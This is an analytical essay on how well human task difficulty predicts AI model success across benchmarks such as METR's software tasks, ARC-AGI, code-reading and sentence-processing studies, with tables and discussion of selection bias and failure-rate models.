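| Continue a number sequence | 90.0% |
| Type out 12 distorted characters | 77.4% |
| Copy a string of nine symbols and spaces | 37.0% |
| Count the zeros in a table of 150 zeros and ones | 27.2% |
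| Complete a six-by-six sudoku | 25.0% |

Belotti and colleagues regard counting zeros as less demanding than addition, so the models seem to do worse on the easier task. But the study didn't test any people, and which task is harder for them depends on how one measures difficulty. A person has to look at 150 cells to count the zeros but at no more than nine digits to do the sum. Counting therefore probably takes people longer, and if it does, solve time would correctly predict which task the models do worse on.

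The models received every task as a screenshot, so some of the failures may come from reading the image. They failed most of the time at copying nine symbols, which needs no arithmetic and hardly any reasoning. Belotti and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to silently change or reformat special characters and spaces. But the addition problems were screenshots too, and no model got one wrong, so the models could clearly read a few ordinary digits.

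A table of 150 cells leaves much less room for error. If a model missed or misread one cell in 115 at random, and its errors never cancelled out, it would get the exact total only 27% of the time. A small weakness in reading dense tables could therefore produce the whole gap. A weakness in keeping count, the explanation Belotti and colleagues favour, could also produce it. Separating the two explanations would require giving the models the same tables as text.

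The time and length limits may also have lowered the models' scores. A model had 120 seconds and about 1,500 words of output, including its reasoning, and an answer that exceeded either limit counted as wrong. That is plenty for a sum but may be tight for a sudoku. The best models still did far better than the average. Gemini 3.1 Pro counted correctly 85% of the time, and GPT-5.2 solved 85% of the sudokus.

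### Scrambled code

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, could compare models directly with people. In an earlier experiment, 50 computer science undergraduates had read short functions in Python or JavaScript and predicted their output. There were 20 functions, each in five versions that do the same thing but differ in how hard they are to read. Le and colleagues gave these to seven small open-weight models. The table shows how often the students and three of the models were right:

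| Version of the code | Students | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | SmolLM3 3B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 64% | 45% | 12% |
| Meaningless names | 39% | 64% | 44% | 13% |
| Misleading names | 38% | 52% | 34% | 10% |
| Scrambled order of steps | 34% | 57% | 38% | 11% |
| Scrambled order and meaningless names | 31% | 56% | 33% | 11% |

Models trained to reason before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill and SmolLM3, tended to fail where the students did. For models trained mainly to follow instructions or write code, such as CodeLlama, the correlation with the students' accuracy was close to zero.

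Reasoning may make models more like people here, but a simpler explanation is that the other models succeeded on only 9% to 23% of attempts. When a model rarely succeeds, its results show little about which tasks are harder for it. The same is true when a model rarely fails. A fairer test would compare SmolLM3 with models that score as well without reasoning.

Even the reasoning models differed from the students in one respect, their response to misleading names. Replacing meaningless names with misleading ones lowered the students' scores by less than one percentage point, but it lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill's by 12 points and SmolLM3's by 10. DeepSeek-R1-Distill scored lowest on the version with misleading names, while the students scored lower on both scrambled versions. An evaluator who saw the model fail a function with misleading names might therefore expect it to fail the scrambled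 one too, because students do worse on that, but on average the model does better on it.

### Confusing sentences

People and models also both have some trouble with sentences that are grammatical but easy to misread. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested seven kinds. Four are garden-path sentences, which lead the reader to an interpretation that later words rule out. One example is "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." Most readers wrongly answer yes when asked whether the man hunted the deer.

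People averaged only 28.3% across the seven kinds of sentence, partly because each word appeared for less than half a second and they had five seconds to answer. The models could see the whole sentence, so their higher scores don't show that they understand such sentences better than an unhurried reader would. The comparison is more useful for showing which kinds are hardest.

Models sometimes agreed very closely with people. Of the 31 models, o4-mini had the highest rank correlation with people, at 0.93. But that figure compares only seven averages, and the best of 31 results will look better than a typical one. For GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, the published success rates give a rank correlation of about 0.7.

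GPT-5 and people differed on which of two sentence types was harder. On sentences with one clause nested inside another, such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat," GPT-5 succeeded 98% of the time and people 32%. On one kind of garden-path sentence, GPT-5's success rate fell to 65%, while people's rose to 42%. Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that nested clauses strain people's working memory, which is less of a limit for models, whereas a garden-path sentence requires the reader to discard a first interpretation.

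At high reasoning effort, GPT-5's success rate on the kind of sentence that people found hardest rose from 32% to 87%. Amouyal and colleagues also tested a version of each sentence without the confusing structure. Only models of middling ability did worse on the confusing version, as people do. The strongest models did well on both versions, and the weakest did badly on both.

### Word puzzles and comparing texts

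A puzzle that is hard for people may be easy for a model that has read more than they have. In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) wrote Dutch puzzles with three clues that point to different meanings of one word. For instance, *advocaat* fits a football coach, an egg-based drink and a lawyer. Three native speakers attempted each of the 200 test puzzles. The two people who did the full set solved 49.5% and 61.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 88.8%.

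All three people failed the same 43 puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol failed the equivalent of only about 22 puzzles in the whole set, so even if all its failures had been among those 43, it would have solved nearly half of them. Failure by all three people was therefore a poor predictor of failure by this model.

Three attempts are too few to measure a solve rate well. If a third of Dutch speakers can solve a puzzle, all three attempts will fail about 30% of the time, so some of the 43 puzzles were probably not especially hard. The clues also came from Wikipedia pages, which models have probably read in training. When van Noord and Voors gave a simple search program those pages and a list of 2,087 possible answers, it found the right word 69% of the time. A model may directly associate the clue with the answer, while people have to recall a minor meaning of a word from memory.

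Sometimes a low human score reflects a badly defined task. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared people with 13 embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers that a computer can compare. Embedding models do some of the same tasks as models that write answers, such as sorting texts by topic or judging how similar two sentences are. Across 16 datasets, people averaged 77.6 out of 100 and the best model averaged 80.1.

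Across the 14 combinations of task and language with published results, the scores of people and the best model have a correlation of about 0.5. The correlation drops to about 0.3 without the tasks that involve ranking documents by relevance, where both score highly. On Arabic sentence similarity, people scored 67.5 and the best model 40.9, but on several English tasks the best models outscored people.

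People scored just 49.2 when sorting scientific papers into groups. The two annotators agreed no more than chance would predict, which suggests that the papers had no single correct grouping. A model can still score well on such a task by learning how the dataset's creators labelled the data. Counting the task as hard for people and easy for models would treat disagreement about the labels as a difference in ability.

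### Choosing tasks that models fail

ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, is designed to contain tasks that people find easy and AI systems find hard, whereas none of the puzzles or sentences above were chosen because a model had failed them. In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule for turning the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

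For ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, the organisers tested hundreds of people and kept tasks that at least two people solved within two attempts. They also removed tasks that earlier programs had solved by trying many possible rules. The tasks were only relatively easy for people, since the average participant solved about 60%.

Scores on ARC-AGI have risen quickly once models began to make progress:

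| Version | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o: about 5% (2024) | Preview of o3: 75.7% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5: about 10% (August 2025) | Gemini 3 Deep Think: 84.6% (February 2026) |

ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. It uses small games without instructions, and its scores depend partly on how many moves the player needs compared with people. People could finish every game, while the leading models scored below 1% at launch.

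In August 2025, human solve time was a poor predictor of GPT-5's performance on ARC-AGI-2. The model failed about nine in ten of these puzzles, which take people minutes, but succeeded half the time on software tasks that take people more than two hours.

That result proves that large reversals exist, but it can't show how common they are. Suppose that human difficulty and difficulty for models follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8. About one task in ten will still be easier than average for people and harder than average for models. A designer who collects only those tasks will see almost no correlation among them:

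| Tasks kept | Correlation | Rise in model difficulty per unit of human difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Harder than average for people | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Harder than average for models | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Easier than average for people and harder than average for models | 0.19 | 0.19 |

In the last row, the designer has removed every task that is easy for both people and models or hard for both. Those tasks produce the correlation, so it would fall even though neither people nor models had changed.

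Choosing tasks by model failure distorts the relation because a task that people find easy gets into the benchmark only if it is unusually hard for models. This makes easy tasks look harder for models than they generally are. Choosing tasks by human difficulty alone doesn't have this effect. The correlation in the second row falls only because the range of difficulty is narrower, and a designer can avoid this by including easy, medium and hard tasks. The tasks at each level of human difficulty are still a fair sample, so the last column stays at 0.80.

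In their 2024 study, Zhou and colleagues drew anagrams at random from words of each length, without checking which ones models could solve, so the errors on short anagrams are not a product of selection. However, they did select the pairs of hard successes and easy failures that they present later. Selection can also affect whole benchmarks. For their 18 scales, Zhou and colleagues left out benchmarks on which models such as GPT-4 scored above 75%, to avoid too many trivial questions.

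Tasks selected because they are hard for one generation of models also tend to be easier for the next, even without special training. Some were selected because of quirks in the older models, and newer models have different quirks. This probably explains part of the rapid rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores, along with better reasoning and developers' efforts to do well on a famous test.

Safety evaluators who pick their proxies from the tasks a model failed create the same bias. They can reduce it by choosing proxies from human data before running the model, and by reporting the model's successes as well as its failures.

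## What makes the link strong or weak

Human solve time predicts model success well on METR's software tasks and poorly in the workplace survey. Noise, narrow ranges and selection explain part of the difference between studies. Much of the rest probably depends on what people do in the extra time, because a longer task is harder for a model only if the additional work creates more chances to fail.

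### Tasks as chains of steps

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, derived a success curve from this idea. Suppose a task is a chain of equal steps, the model has the same independent chance q of getting through each one, and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then qⁿ. If the number of steps is proportional to human solve time t, and h is the model's time horizon, this becomes

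P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

The failure rate per minute of human time is constant, so the chance of success halves each time the task grows by one time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work has a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's. An hour-long task has the same chance of success whether it is treated as one 60-minute step or six 10-minute steps.

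METR's logistic curve falls more slowly on long tasks than Ord's curve, which assumes a constant failure rate. For a model with a two-hour horizon, an eight-hour task is four horizons long, so Ord's curve gives a success rate of 1/16, or about 6%. The logistic curve, with a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, gives 23%. To reach 80% success, the model needs tasks about 3 times shorter than its horizon on Ord's curve (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32) and 5 times shorter on the logistic curve. METR measured a factor of 4 to 6, which favours the logistic curve. Ord judged that the two curves fit METR's data about equally well and preferred the constant rate because it has one parameter instead of two.

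The chain argument also implies a minimum slope of about 0.69, meaning that the log-odds of success should fall by at least that much each time the number of steps doubles. The minimum applies to short tasks, where failures are rare and doubling the steps doubles the chance of failure. The drop is larger on longer tasks, reaching 0.96 per doubling around the horizon. METR's slope of 0.6 is a little below the minimum and the workplace slope of 0.08 is far below it, so a simple chain can't explain either result without some addition.

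### Recovery from mistakes

One possible addition is a failure rate that falls as the task goes on. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the failure rate is constant if one parameter equals 1 and falls if it is below 1. Leading models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and METR's human testers had 0.37. Hamilton took this to mean that people are better at correcting their errors. Because of Hamilton's result, Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). The result doesn't favour the Weibull curve over METR's, however, because each fitted better for seven models.

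The human testers clearly depart from a constant failure rate. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate would give them 6% at six hours and 0.4% at twelve, but their actual success rate was still above 20%. (Ord's 2025 paper mistakenly gives 6.25% for twelve hours.)

A falling rate can also appear when no single task has one. Ord had pointed out in 2025 that some tasks may be easier than others per minute of human time. Imagine that half of all tasks have a constant failure rate with a horizon of 40 minutes for some model, and the other half have one with a horizon of eight hours. The average over both kinds is almost the same as METR's logistic curve:

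| Task length | One constant rate, two-hour horizon | Logistic curve, two-hour horizon | Equal mix of two constant rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 86% | 87% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 65% | 64% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 48% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 35% | 36% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 23% | 25% |
| 16 hours | 0.4% | 14% | 13% |

The model almost never completes an eight-hour task of the harder kind, so nearly all its successes at that length are on the easier kind. The model therefore appears to fail less often later in a task, although it never recovers from a mistake.

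*Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that any logistic curve with a slope of 0.69 per doubling or less is an exact mixture of constant-rate curves. Failure rates that rise during each task could also produce such a curve, so the success curve alone can't show whether models recover from errors. Hamilton's comparison with people has a further problem, because the human results mix testers of different ability as well as tasks of different difficulty.

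Repeated runs can help show whether a model's failure rate changes during a task. If every task has a constant failure rate, two successes on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a similar two-hour task, since both require the model to get through two hours of steps. If the failure rate falls during a task, two fresh one-hour runs are less likely to both succeed than one two-hour run, so a single task with the same chance of success as the two runs is longer than two hours. If the rate rises, that task is shorter than two hours. For the strongest models in METR's newer data, the median estimate of its length was about 86 minutes. No model had a 95% interval entirely above two hours, so these data provide no evidence that failure rates fall.

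The results don't establish that the rates rise either. Nine of the ten strongest models had intervals entirely below two hours, but none did when the analysis used only tasks with measured human times. The method also assumes that a long task is like a short one continued. If difficulty for models grew faster than human time from one task to the next, the results would look the same. Settling this would require running the same task repeatedly at several lengths.

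A constant failure rate is compatible with good recovery from mistakes, although Ord inferred from it that agents recover badly. If a model repairs nine in ten mistakes, no matter when they occur, its failure rate is a tenth as high and its horizon ten times as long, but the curve keeps its shape. Better recovery can therefore lengthen a model's horizon without changing how well task length predicts its success. Transcripts are better evidence about recovery. When Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed runs, they found that GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31, and o1 in only 2 of 32. o1 gave up too early more often, in 16 runs compared with GPT-4's 8, though its failures were on harder tasks.

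### How much tasks of the same length differ

The mixture explanation requires tasks of equal length to differ widely in difficulty, and METR's tasks do. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that one standard deviation of the difficulty not explained by human time is equivalent to multiplying that time by 4.7. A ten-minute task that is one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is about as hard for a model as a typical 47-minute task.

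Errors in the human times produce some of this spread, but the rest must come from real differences between what is hard for people and what is hard for models.

### What models have seen in training

A task that takes people a long time may be easy for a model that has seen many similar ones. METR could partly test this because the instructions and solutions for 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks in its newer suite are public, so models could have seen them in training. Leaving out these tasks changed most models' time horizons by only 5 to 10%, sometimes upwards. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon dropped a lot, mainly because of RE-Bench. But Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and the model is generally good at optimisation problems like those in RE-Bench.

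That result is evidence that memorised solutions aren't a major cause, but it doesn't test the effect of practice on similar problems. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's original tasks take people between one and four hours, and that all their topics are public. A developer could lengthen its model's horizon by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to. This is a conjecture, and removing the public tasks wouldn't reveal such training.

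A simple search program solved most of the Dutch word puzzles once it had the relevant Wikipedia pages, so a program with the right text can avoid the work that people find difficult. It is unknown whether GPT-5.6 Sol solved them that way. A direct test would vary how often a technique appears in a model's training text and compare the model's success on problems that people find equally hard.

### Limits on human memory and speed

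Some tasks take people a long time for reasons that hardly affect a model. Someone who types 40 words a minute needs an hour to copy out 2,400 words, however easy the text is to reproduce. METR notes that when models solve a task, they are usually much faster than people. Ord gives the example of rote mathematics, which would take people an extremely long time but which AI can do quickly.

The evidence that human limits on speed and memory weaken the link is indirect. The time METR's testers spent reading instructions may be part of why human solve time predicts model success so poorly on tasks that take 2 to 30 minutes. The best evidence on memory is GPT-5's near-perfect score on nested clauses that most people misunderstood, but it is only a conjecture that people failed because they ran out of working memory. Researchers could test the effect of speed by subtracting reading and typing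 time from METR's solve times and checking whether the remainder predicts model success better.

### Limits on what models can perceive

Poor perception makes some tasks hard for models even though people do them almost without effort. METR attributes models' short time horizons on desktop tasks partly to poor perception, and puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

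Inaccurate mouse clicks could explain the whole gap between desktop tasks and coding. The best evidence is that more than three quarters of OSWorld failures involved them. Suppose a model succeeds on 12% of desktop tasks. If accurate clicking turned three quarters of its failures into successes, its success rate would rise to 78%, and at a slope of 0.6 its time horizon would become about 40 times longer. This is an upper limit, because many of those runs might have failed later for other reasons.

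Counting errors doesn't prove that bad clicks cause the gap on desktop tasks, and they may not explain the similar gap on WebArena. Running the same desktop tasks with and without a text description of the screen would show how much the description matters.

If poor perception affects all desktop tasks about equally, human time could still predict which of them are harder for a model. It would fail only in comparisons between desktop and coding tasks. Training exposure and human memory can vary from task to task, so they can also disrupt the ranking within a domain.

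### Training on work that a program can check

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so it probably improves models more at some kinds of work than at others. Newsroom America reports that it is harder to apply where success takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. METR's tests from November 2026 fit this explanation, but their coding and judgement tasks differ in many ways besides how easy they are to check.

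Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress on several measures sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. It suggests that coding and maths are natural targets for reinforcement learning, and that work that is harder to verify may not have sped up as much. The latter is conjecture, because the measures include little data from outside coding and maths.

The same cause may affect benchmarks in general. METR points out that any task a program can grade can also be used to train models, so it is hard to build such tasks without overestimating how well models do real work. When an evaluator uses an automatically graded task as a proxy for a real step that no program can grade, models may therefore have had very different amounts of practice on the two.

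Mertens and colleagues suggest that the kind of work also explains why their slope is so much shallower than METR's. METR's tasks mostly have definite answers, while much of the work in the survey is open-ended. But their own data don't show this pattern. In the full sample, a tenfold increase in duration lowers the log-odds of success by 0.29 in computer and mathematical jobs and by 0.28 in management. This is a weak test, because workers judged written answers in both cases and no program checked any code. A better test would be to train two copies of a model, only one with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and compare their slopes on both kinds of work.

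### The cases compared

The correlation is strongest for tasks that span a very wide range of difficulty and are graded by a program. Neither feature seems to be enough alone. The link is weak for exams, which have definite answers but cover a narrow range of difficulty, and for the workplace survey, which covers a wide range but relies on one worker's opinion of each answer. However, this comparison can't isolate the effect of either feature, because the measures of human difficulty differ too.

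In the table, a positive correlation means that tasks harder for people are also harder for models. Slopes show the change per doubling of the human measure.

| Case | Human measure | Range of difficulty | Grading | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of METR's original software tasks | Solve time, some estimated | 1 second to 30 hours | Program | Correlation 0.89 with success averaged over models; typical slope 0.6 |
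| HCAST tasks alone | Solve time, some estimated | 1 minute to 30 hours | Program | Correlation roughly 0.6, by a rough estimate |
| METR's newer suite, middle range | Solve time, some estimated | 2 to 30 minutes | Program | Almost none |
| Cybench | Time of first human solution | Only challenges that a model solved | Program | Correlation 0.67 |
| LiveCodeBench | Guessed solve time | 8 to 40 minutes | Program | Slope about 1.4 |
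| LiveCodeBench Pro | Problem rating from contest results | Below 2,000 to above 3,000 | Program | o4-mini-high: 83% on easy problems, 54% on medium, 0% on hard |
| FrontierMath | Mathematicians' difficulty rating | Undergraduate to research level | Program | Clear in 2025, not visible in 2026 |
| Spanish specialist exams | Solve rate | Four professional exams | Answer key | Correlation 0.40 |
| US medical licensing exams | Solve rate | One exam at a time | Answer key | Correlation 0.08 to 0.27 |
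| GPQA Diamond | Experts' time | Narrow | Answer key | Noisy; weak for strong models |
| Video-MME | Video length | Group averages from 81 seconds to 41 minutes | Answer key | Slope about 0.18 |
| Workplace survey | Workers' estimates of duration | Mostly half an hour to 25 hours | One worker's rating | Slope 0.08 |
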